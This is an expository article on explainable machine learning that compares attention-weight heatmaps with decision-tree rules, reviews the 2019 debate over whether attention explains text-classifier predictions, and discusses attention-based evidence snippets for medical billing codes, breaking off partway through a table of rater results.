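# Attention-based explanations and decision-tree rules: how they work and where they fail in practice

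## Attention weights, decision rules and what counts as an explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a page of hospital notes, into a prediction. A training procedure, not a programmer, produces the rule for doing this, by fitting it to past data. In most modern models, this rule consists of too many numbers for anyone to understand by reading them. Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to recover reasons for these predictions, such as which words in the notes led to a diagnosis or which facts about the applicant led to a refusal.

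Explanation methods differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. It alters the input and records how the prediction changes. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the common steps as sampling data, intervening on it, collecting the new predictions and aggregating them. The two best-known model-agnostic methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many altered copies of one input, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features using a formula from cooperative game theory. Both produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction.

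A model-specific explanation uses the internal parts of one kind of model, such as attention weights or the splits in a decision tree. A bank that replaces its decision tree with a neural network therefore has to replace its explanation method too. But a model-specific method can draw on information that a model-agnostic one can't use. *Learning to Explain* (2026) lists three problems with using LIME and SHAP, which are model-agnostic, on text models: they ignore attention, they need many runs of the model, and the altered sentences they test can be so unlike real ones that the model's response means little. *Transparent AI* (2025) calls model-specific techniques "generally more precise".

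Access to a model's internals does not settle what the numbers found there mean. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evidence from its interpretation, which people usually conflate. An attention weight is evidence, an objective quantity that anyone can read out of the model. The statement that a high weight marks an important word is an interpretation, and it can be false even when the weight is correct. There is almost no gap between evidence and interpretation in a small decision tree, because the tests that a case passes are the whole computation. The gap remains large for attention because of the arithmetic involved.

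### How a transformer computes attention weights

The transformer is the design behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a text and small square patches in an image. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model). Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others.

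To do so the layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of the token under revision and the key of another token together determine a score, their dot product. The value is the information which that other token can pass on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

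where d is the length of a query or key vector. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push the softmax into a region where training stalls. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results for one token lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These results are the attention weights. An attention weight is thus the share that a token's value vector receives when the layer builds the next representation of a token.

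Attention weights leave out the values they multiply, as a small example shows. Suppose three tokens A, B and C have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let the values be single numbers instead of vectors: 0.1 for A, 2.0 for B and -1.0 for C.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
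|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.489 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | -1.0 | -0.090 |

The output is the sum of the last column, 0.466, and nearly all of it comes from B. A heatmap of the weights would colour token A darkest because A has almost two thirds of the attention. But A has the smallest contribution in absolute value, smaller even than C's, although C's weight is only about a seventh of A's.

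Real models show the same effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured it in BERT, a transformer that reads text, on 992 Wikipedia passages. For each token they computed the length of the weighted value vector (after the head's output matrix), the vector counterpart of the last column above. Earlier work had reported that the separator token, which marks the end of each text segment in BERT's input, draws remarkably large weights. Its contribution by weighted length was small, because the large weights were largely cancelled by short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and unweighted vector length was -0.69 for separators, compared with -0.06 for ordinary words. The distortion is therefore worst on separators and punctuation, and dropping those tokens from a heatmap avoids much of it. Some distortion remains, because unweighted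 vector lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, and frequent words had systematically shorter vectors, which the weights did not reflect.

The correction for length applies to a single attention computation, and a transformer contains many. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight side by side in every layer. Each computation, called a head, has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A residual connection around each of these two parts adds the part's input to its output, so a token's new vector includes its old one as well as what attention added. The original model uses six such layers to read the input and six more to write the output.

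Attention weights are hard to interpret as statements about individual words for several reasons. The version of BERT that Kobayashi and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a passage of 128 tokens produces 128 × 128 weights in each head, about 2.4 million in total. To get one score per word, a researcher has to choose how to combine them. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanations for attention-based models, averaging over the heads is common, and some studies use only the last layer's weights. Different choices can give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Attention weights also leave out the information carried by the residual connection. From the second layer on, the vector at a word's position already contains information from neighbouring words, so a weight on that position does not measure attention to that word alone.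 In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as the likely reason attention weights do not generally explain predictions faithfully.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) nonetheless defends attention weights as a signal from inside the model with a direct interpretation, and considers their use justified where the aim is to be faithful to the architecture. That argument is sound within its scope, because the weights are exactly the proportions in which a head mixed its value vectors, but most users of a heatmap want to know which words decided the prediction. The weights also require almost no extra computation, since the model produces them anyway. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) counts this in their favour, but observes that people often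 treat them as an aid to visualization rather than a definitive explanation, because they do not consistently match the importance of features. Since the 2019 experiments on text classifiers that opened the dispute, opinion has moved towards the view of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that attention is "at best a partial input-feature attribution".

### From a decision tree to a set of rules

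A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests on its features. It begins at the root, and each answer determines the next test until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. CART, the standard algorithm for building a tree, dates from 1984. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* describe its search as greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the cut-off that most improves a split criterion and never reconsiders that choice. Searching this way saves computing time. The scikit-learn manual page *Decision Trees* notes that finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem under several definitions of "best", which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

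Suppose a lender has 100 past applications, 50 approved and 50 refused, and three facts about each applicant: income (low or high), time in the current job (short or long) and whether they have arrears on earlier debts. Decision trees often choose splits using Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group (with replacement) had different outcomes. If a share p of the group was approved, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). For the full set it is 0.5, the maximum.

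- Income divides the applicants into 50 with high income, of whom 45 won approval, and 50 with low income, of whom 5 did. Both groups have an impurity of 0.18.
- Employment divides them into 60 with a short time in the job (18 approvals) and 40 with a long one (32 approvals), for a weighted average impurity of 0.38.
- Arrears set apart 20 applicants whom the lender refused without exception, but leave 80 with 50 approvals, for an average of 0.375.

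Splitting on income reduces impurity the most, so income becomes the root. The algorithm then repeats the process in each branch. Of the 50 low-income applicants, 40 had been in their jobs a short time, and the lender refused them all. The other 10 had been in their jobs a long time, and the lender refused the 5 with arrears and approved the 5 without. Splitting this branch on time in the job leaves an average impurity of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for arrears, so the algorithm tests time in the job next and then arrears. In the high-income branch, a single test of arrears separates the 5 refusals from the 45 approvals. Every leaf is now pure, so the tree stops growing. Real data seldom divide this cleanly, and an unrestricted tree fits chance patterns in its training data, so practitioners limit the tree's depth, require a minimum number of cases per leaf or prune branches afterwards.

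The finished tree has five leaves. The sequence of tests from the root to one of them is a decision path, and joining its tests with "and" turns the path into an if-then rule:

1. If income is low and employment is short, refuse.
2. If income is low, employment is long and there are arrears, refuse.
3. If income is low, employment is long and there are no arrears, approve.
4. If income is high and there are arrears, refuse.
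5. If income is high and there are no arrears, approve.

Every applicant satisfies exactly one of the five rules. Someone with a low income, ten years in the same job and a missed repayment falls under rule 2, which lists every test the tree applied to her. *Decision Trees and Rule-Based Models*, a textbook chapter on credit scoring, credits this readability with keeping trees in use through three decades of competing methods, because regulators can inspect the rules and compliance staff can rewrite them one by one when the law changes. A rule can still contain conditions that the prediction did not need. Interpretability also depends on the size of the tree. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, if he used it at all, although one can still read the rule for a single case in a larger tree.

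A tree ensemble has no single path that explains its decision. A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their votes, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the combined errors of the earlier trees. Suppose a forest has three trees. The first refuses an applicant because of arrears, the second refuses him because of short employment, and the third approves him because of high income. The forest refuses him by two votes to one, but none of the three paths is the reason for that result. Joining the two refusing paths into one rule would suggest that the forest required both conditions together, which no tree in it did. A forest of 500 trees has 500 paths for each decision, so explaining an ensemble means computing something new from its trees. Sarpong and Commey point to TreeSHAP, which uses the tree structure to calculate exact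 SHAP scores in polynomial time. These scores are feature attributions, not if-then rules. The alternative is to extract a short set of rules that approximates the ensemble.

### What makes an explanation good

Attention heatmaps and extracted rules can both be wrong about the model, and researchers use a handful of terms to say how.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. If the loan tree refuses an applicant under rule 4, a faithful explanation can cite her arrears but not her short time in the job, because rule 4 doesn't test employment.

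Plausibility is how correct an explanation looks to a person, whether or not the model works that way. A heatmap centred on a tumour will satisfy a radiologist even if the model classified the scan by a hospital's stamp in the corner. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports that researchers often measure plausibility by how much the model's highlights overlap with those of human annotators.

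In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which describes the model's reasoning. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending. If the judge believes that the explanation is faithful, one that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though none of the highlights described the model's reasoning. The warning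 also applies to attention and to models with a reputation for transparency, because Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified.

The usual way to check is a removal test, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues give it a formula. If m(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class and r is the set of highlighted words, then

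comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

If a model assigns a diagnosis a probability of 0.90 and deleting the five highlighted words lowers it to 0.35, the score is the difference, 0.55. A drop to only 0.88 would suggest that the model hardly relied on those words. A companion measure, sufficiency, tests whether the model still makes the same prediction when given only the highlighted words.

The test treats the contributions of features as independent, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly decline to endorse. When a note contains the word "pneumonia" twice, deleting one mention may change nothing even though the model relied on the word. Removing words also produces text unlike the training data, so a fall in the prediction may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the missing words. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called ROAR, which retrains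 the model after the removal and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after removing features at random. ROAR is among the more defensible tests, but also among the most computationally demanding, because each measurement requires training a new model. Sarpong and Commey also report evidence that popular measures of faithfulness agree only weakly with one another, so a method can rank first on one and last on another, and a single good score on a removal test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the verdict "faithful or not" with a graded one, because they argue that every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about it somewhere.

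Fidelity is the share of cases on which an extracted rule set gives the same prediction as the model it was taken from. It applies only to explanations that can make predictions, as a rule set can. A list of ten rules that agrees with a random forest on 940 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 94%. Because fidelity compares the rules with the forest rather than with the true outcomes, rules that copy the forest's mistakes score well. High fidelity also does not guarantee faithfulness, because two models can agree on nearly every case while using different tests to make their predictions.

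Stability is the degree to which an explanation or rule set stays the same when the training data or random seed changes slightly. The LMU Munich slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* compare two trees trained on a breast-cancer data set of 699 cases, one on all the cases and the other with a single case removed. The two trees gave the same answer on 681 of the remaining 698 cases, but their structure looked very different. A doctor who took the first tree's rules for medical knowledge would have learned different rules from the second, although the trees' predictions were almost the same. According to scikit-learn, combining many trees reduces this problem. However, the combined model no longer has a single path of rules behind each prediction.

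*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) notes that explanations from two model-agnostic methods, LIME and the sampling version of SHAP, vary noticeably from run to run, even on an unchanged model, unless the user samples more altered inputs. Attention weights and decision paths are the same every time they are read from a fixed model on a fixed input, but they vary when the model is retrained.

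## The 2019 dispute over attention weights in text classifiers

The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions began with classifiers built on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older and simpler design than the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running vector. A bidirectional LSTM reads from both ends, so each position gets a vector, called its hidden state, with information from the words on either side. A single attention layer weights the hidden states, and the classifier bases its prediction on their weighted sum. Because there is only one layer and one weight per word, a heatmap can show the weights directly, without combining them first. Attention weights ought to be easier to defend as explanations here than in BERT, which has 144 heads.

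In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this design on sentiment analysis, topic classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. In one, the model predicted whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes. In the other, it predicted whether a patient's anemia was acute or chronic; every patient in that task had anemia. The summaries averaged 1,858 tokens for diabetes and 2,188 for anemia. The LSTM reached F1 scores of 0.79 on diabetes and 0.92 on anemia (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score).

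Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they would rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and a very different set of weights would change the prediction.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

They compared the attention ranking of the words with rankings from two simple measures. The gradient is how quickly the prediction changes as the input at one word changes, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0.

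| Task and class | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, encoder without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, negative | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.47 means that the two rankings agree on about 74% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant in nearly every hospital note, but Jain and Wallace attributed this to the notes' length, since even a weak correlation is significant in a long document.

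The last column comes from a model that computes each word's hidden state from that word alone. Its attention weights agreed with the gradients on about 84% of word pairs for diabetes and 90% for anemia. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's results differed because it mixes in context from other words. An LSTM's hidden state can contain information from any word in the note, but a heatmap shows the attention weight for that state only on the word at its position.

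An invented example shows how recurrence can make a prediction insensitive to the attention weights. In the phrase "known diabetic patient", the words have attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each hidden state contributes a score for diabetes, and the classifier averages the scores using those weights and converts the result to a probability. Without recurrence, only "diabetic" carries any evidence, so the scores might be 0, 2.5 and 0. The weighted average is then 2.0 and the probability is 0.88. Swapping the weights of "diabetic" and "patient" lowers the probability to 0.56. In an LSTM, the neighbouring hidden states also carry evidence from "diabetic", so the scores might be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The original weights again give 0.88, but the same swap now gives 0.89, so the heatmap highlights a different word while the prediction barely changes.

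Kendall's τ is a crude measure for documents this long. A note of 1,858 words has about 1.7 million word pairs, and only about 0.5% of them involve any of the five most important words. Attention could identify all five correctly and still get a low τ because it ranked the hundreds of unimportant words differently from the other measures. The diabetes results give some reason to suspect this, because the correlation is lower for the positive class, even though the experiments with altered weights found attention most influential there. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words add noise. They answered that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This is a good answer for the ranking of the whole note, but they conceded that attention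 might still agree with the other measures about the top few words.

### Changing the weights and keeping the prediction

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was small even when a single word had originally held a large share of the attention. One of their examples is a hostile film review that the model scored 0.01, meaning clearly negative. Judging by the heatmap, the word "waste" was largely responsible, but shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

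They also searched for the most misleading weights possible. If α is the original set of weights and ŷ the prediction, the search looks for an alternative set α′ that solves

maximize JSD(α′, α) subject to |ŷ(α′) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 0.69, its maximum, when no word has weight in both. The full procedure searched for several such sets of weights at once and favored sets that differed from one another. For many texts, it found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum. In the film review, the alternative weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", with no visible effect on the score.

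The results were different for notes that the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction substantially, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes substantially when attention moves off them. For notes classified as not diabetic, the search easily found very different weights that gave the same prediction. This makes sense, since notes on patients without diabetes rarely contain a word that rules it out, and many different weightings of uninformative words will lead to the same negative prediction.

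### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a trained model does not assign attention arbitrarily, because the attention layer's parameters are learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and replaced them separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce the replacements. An average film review has 179 words, and the replacement weights had to preserve only one number, the model's output, so it would be surprising if a search for such weights failed. Jain and Wallace had also noted that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

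Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. A note might mention insulin in one paragraph and a diabetes clinic in another. Either passage could support the diagnosis, so highlighting the insulin is not a mistake just because highlighting the clinic would have worked too. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility but maintained that the model should then highlight both passages.

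Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what the reader wants from it. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no reason to require uniqueness if the reader wants a plausible rationale. They thought people should judge the highlights, as researchers had already done for attention-based explanations of medical codes. They granted that the requirement is well defined if the reader wants a faithful account of how the model connects its input to its output. If one model can produce the same prediction with several very different sets of attention weights, the weights do not show how it made that prediction.

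The uniqueness objection is more convincing for the insulin example than for the film review. The word "was" is not a second good reason to call a film bad. If the prediction stays the same when attention concentrates on "was", the hidden state at that position most likely already contained the sentiment of the surrounding words. The second heatmap is then evidence against the first, because it shows that a weight on a position is not necessarily a weight on the word there.

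Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention. They retrained the LSTM with the attention weights fixed to be equal for every word. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 (in their reproduction of the original model) to 0.706, and on anemia from 0.938 to 0.899. On AG News, where the model separates business stories from world news, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does equally well without learned attention, there is no reason to expect the weights to be informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped AG News and a set of newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey from the rest of their study. Learned attention made almost no difference on the newsgroup posts, which had produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's tests of text classifiers, 0.08 and 0.13.

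*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) similarly found that using uniform instead of learned attention weights had little effect on text classification, but warned that conclusions about classification might not hold for other tasks, such as translation. Jain and Wallace's question-answering results are mixed on this point. On CNN news articles, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.20, lower than on the hospital notes, but Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that shuffling the weights changed the answers considerably.

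### Training an adversary

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the predictions of the first while using different attention weights. Its loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where *a* marks the new model and *b* the original. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their predictions, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the difference between their weights. A larger λ rewards the model for moving its weights further away, at the risk of worse imitation. Unlike the search for each text separately, this produces one set of parameters that has to work for every note.

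On diabetes, with λ at 0.0002, Wiegreffe and Pinter's new model had the same F1 as the original, 0.775, while the two models' attention weights diverged by 0.41 on average. On anemia, the new model had a divergence of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.942. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated in some tasks, as Jain and Wallace had claimed, although the search on individual texts had made this look easier than it was.

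"Attention is not not Explanation" also tested how much the weights vary without an adversary, by training the original design eight times from different random seeds. For notes on patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between seeds, which made the adversary's success on those notes less impressive. It also means that a hospital that retrained its classifier could see the heatmap highlight different words in the same note.

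In one test, they checked whether the LSTM's attention weights carry information that another model can use. They built a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights fixed in advance. If the LSTM's weights mark informative words, they should help a model that has no context of its own. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb film reviews |
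|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. On the diabetes and film-review data, the adversarial weights were much worse. This is good evidence that ordinary training gives attention weights useful information that adversarial training removes.

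The diabetes comparison is harder to interpret because the adversarial model was also a poorer classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to 0.001 for this test, and at that setting the model's F1 was 0.690, so the score of 0.503 does not come from an equally good model with different attention weights. The film reviews are stronger evidence, because there the adversarial model kept an F1 of 0.905 and its weights still failed as a guide.

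On anemia, the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the high proportion of positive cases and the handful of telling words in those notes, which made it hard to train the adversary away from the useful weights. The adversarial weights diverged from the originals by about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks, a small gap to account for such a different result. A difference in performance would also have been harder to detect on anemia, since uniform weights alone scored 0.873.

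### Erasing hidden states

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers above. This is a weaker requirement than linking the weights to the original words, which they did not test. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and ran the classifier again.

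Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights were somewhat informative. But even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4, erasing either one often had nearly the same effect, and erasing the top item left the predicted class unchanged in the great majority of cases. One reason may be that several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal its topic.

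Serrano and Smith erased items in ranked order until the predicted class changed, which should take few erasures if the ranking is good. They compared the order given by attention weights with the order given by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight. In all 16 models whose encoders mixed context, the gradient order changed the class with fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. For models that attended over single words, they often had to erase a large part of the text in either order, and an explanation made up of hundreds of words is of little use to a reader.

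This experiment also interferes with trained weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection partly applies to it. But both orders use the same erasure procedure, so any damage it causes affects both. The comparison still favours gradients, because a gradient with respect to a weight is designed to predict what happens when that weight changes. Serrano and Smith did not treat the gradient order as a gold standard. They only needed to show that attention often missed a smaller set of decisive items.

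The type of encoder also mattered here. When each hidden state drew on only two neighbours to either side, the predicted class changed after far fewer erasures than with a recurrent encoder. When hidden states used no context, attention generally did at least as well as gradients. Two research groups thus independently found that attention weights are most informative in models where each hidden state mainly reflects its own word.

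### Length and direction

Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives large attention weights to separator tokens but multiplies those weights by short vectors. This suggests a second reason why changing a weight might not change a prediction, which is that the vector it multiplies may be short. Earlier researchers had altered the separator weights and found that BERT's word predictions hardly changed.

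Correcting the weights for vector length can also improve results outside BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match the words of each sentence with those of its translation. In the best layer, the alignment error rate against reference alignments, averaged over five random seeds, was 29.8% for raw weights and 25.0% for corrected weights. A standard word-alignment tool, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. This shows that the correction recovers real correspondences between words, but the experiment does not test whether the highlighted words determined the translation.

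Neither raw attention nor attention corrected by length can be negative, so neither can distinguish a word that supports a prediction from one that counts against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how often this misleads. They removed the feature with the largest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. Confidence should fall if the feature had supported the prediction, so they counted any rise as a violation.

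With LSTMs and convolutional networks, raw attention produced violations in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on AG News. The model classified one Yelp review containing "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative, but attention gave both phrases positive weights, as if the praise had contributed to the negative classification. On questions about pictures, where some of the models were transformers, the violation rate was 40%. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the rates to 2% on Yelp, 3% on AG News and 6% on the picture questions.

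Liu and colleagues emphasized the missing sign as a cause, but their breakdown suggests that it is only part of the cause. When they multiplied the weights by the size of the gradient and discarded its sign, the explanation still could not show that a word counted against the prediction, yet violations fell to 15% on Yelp and 7% on AG News. Keeping only the sign gave 16% and 18%. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a better top word. Like other removal tests, this one also has the weakness of giving the model unfamiliar inputs, although Liu and colleagues averaged three ways of removing features to limit this.

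Attention weights have no sign, which is a practical problem for clinical readers. A phrase such as "no history of diabetes" may get a large weight because it lowers the predicted probability, but a heatmap shows it in the same colour as a phrase that raises the probability.

### What changes with transformers

Most of these results come from LSTMs and may not carry over to the models that replaced them. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the rank correlations with an LSTM and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A transformer has many layers of attention, so they condensed its weights into one score per token with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers. They compared these scores with those from five feature-attribution methods, including LIME, two versions of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up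 gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

On DistilBERT, attention correlated weakly with every other method, with a mean τ between 0.05 and 0.27 over five data sets, compared with 0.01 to 0.32 on the LSTM. But the other methods also stopped agreeing with one another on DistilBERT, so these results do not clearly confirm Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. The correlation between the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, fell from 0.70 to 0.11. Only pairs that shared most of their computation still correlated moderately.

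This weakens the original argument, because Jain and Wallace could treat the low correlation as a problem for attention only when the other measures broadly agreed with each other. If no two independent methods agree, a low correlation between attention and another method doesn't show which is wrong. Neely and colleagues also gave an example in which most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words in a short film review, but their average τ was 0.01 because they ranked the remaining words differently.

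Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, including attempts to repair it. Mohankumar and colleagues, for instance, had trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states less alike, which raised attention's correlation with Integrated Gradients. Neely and colleagues cited this rise as an example of evidence they no longer accepted. They suggested instead trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. Such checks can help in choosing a display that moderators or doctors find usable, but they are subject to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness.

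### What each side established

Jain and Wallace established that in a recurrent classifier, a high attention weight on a word is not sufficient evidence that the word drove the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply does not refute that conclusion, and Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments support it using a different method. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that trained weights are not arbitrary. The weights contain information about which words are useful for a task, and a network without access to context can use that information.

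These findings are compatible because they apply at different levels. The diagnostic network scores a set of weights over a whole collection of notes, where errors on individual notes can average out. A doctor looking at a heatmap wants to understand one prediction from one patient's note. Weights that are informative on average can still highlight the wrong phrase in that note, or highlight the right phrase without showing that it counted against the diagnosis.

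The diabetes results suggest that a heatmap is more trustworthy when the model predicts diabetes and puts most of the weight on a few specific terms, because changing the weights is then likely to change the prediction. When the model predicts no diabetes, very different heatmaps would often fit the same output, so the highlighted words are weak evidence of why it ruled the disease out.

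## Highlighted evidence for billing codes in hospital records

After a patient leaves hospital, a medical coder reads the record and translates each diagnosis and procedure into a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). These codes largely determine how much the hospital receives for the stay. ICD-9, the older version, has about 14,000 codes, and the American version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 for diagnoses and 82,000 for procedures. In MIMIC-III, the hospital database that Jain and Wallace used, the average discharge summary has 16 codes.

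Software can suggest billing codes, but without a highlighted passage, a coder checking a suggestion or an insurer questioning the bill has to search thousands of words for its basis. According to Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, coding software must supply text evidence to justify its codes. Not every mention in the record qualifies. For example, a procedure code needs a procedure or operative note, and nursing notes do not count as a source of codes.

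### Separate attention weights for each code

The hospital-note classifiers in the 2019 dispute answered one question about each note, so one set of attention weights was enough. A coding model answers thousands. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, therefore gave every code its own weights over the note, a design known as per-label attention. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, used a version of it in RAC, a transformer-based coding model from the company AKASA. The weights for code i are

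wᵢ = softmax(eᵢUᵀ/√d)

where U holds one vector for each token in the note, eᵢ is a vector that RAC computes from the title of the code, and d is the length of eᵢ. This is the transformer's attention formula with a code in place of the query token. The model averages the token vectors using these weights and predicts from the result whether the code applies. The words "septic shock" can thus have a large weight for a sepsis code and almost none for hypertension.

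To extract a snippet, Kim and colleagues found the four consecutive tokens with the highest total weight and added five tokens on either side, so the coder sees 14 tokens.

In one sample question, on the code for dental caries, the four top-scoring tokens in a snippet were "and right heart catheterization", and the words "multiple dental extractions" appeared only among the tokens added around them. A snippet from a competing method had abdominal surgery at its centre and dental extractions beside it. Readers could accept either snippet because of words that the method had not ranked highest.

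### What lay people and professional coders thought of the snippets

Mullenbach and colleagues had already asked for ratings of such snippets, and those from their model received the most "highly informative" ratings. But earlier evaluations of this kind typically used fewer than 100 samples. Kim and colleagues used 3,813 predicted codes, each with one snippet from RAC's attention weights and one from a simpler linear model trained to reproduce RAC's predictions for that code, a technique called knowledge distillation. The linear models give each word a fixed weight, so they are small and easy to deploy, but they were less accurate than RAC, with an F1 of 46.0% compared with 58.6%.

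Two annotators without coding experience and six certified professional coders rated every snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. They did not know which method had produced each one, and the order of the two snippets varied.

| Snippets from | Raters | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Informative or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lay | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.75% |
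| Attention | Professional | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.34% |
| Linear models | Lay | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.25% |
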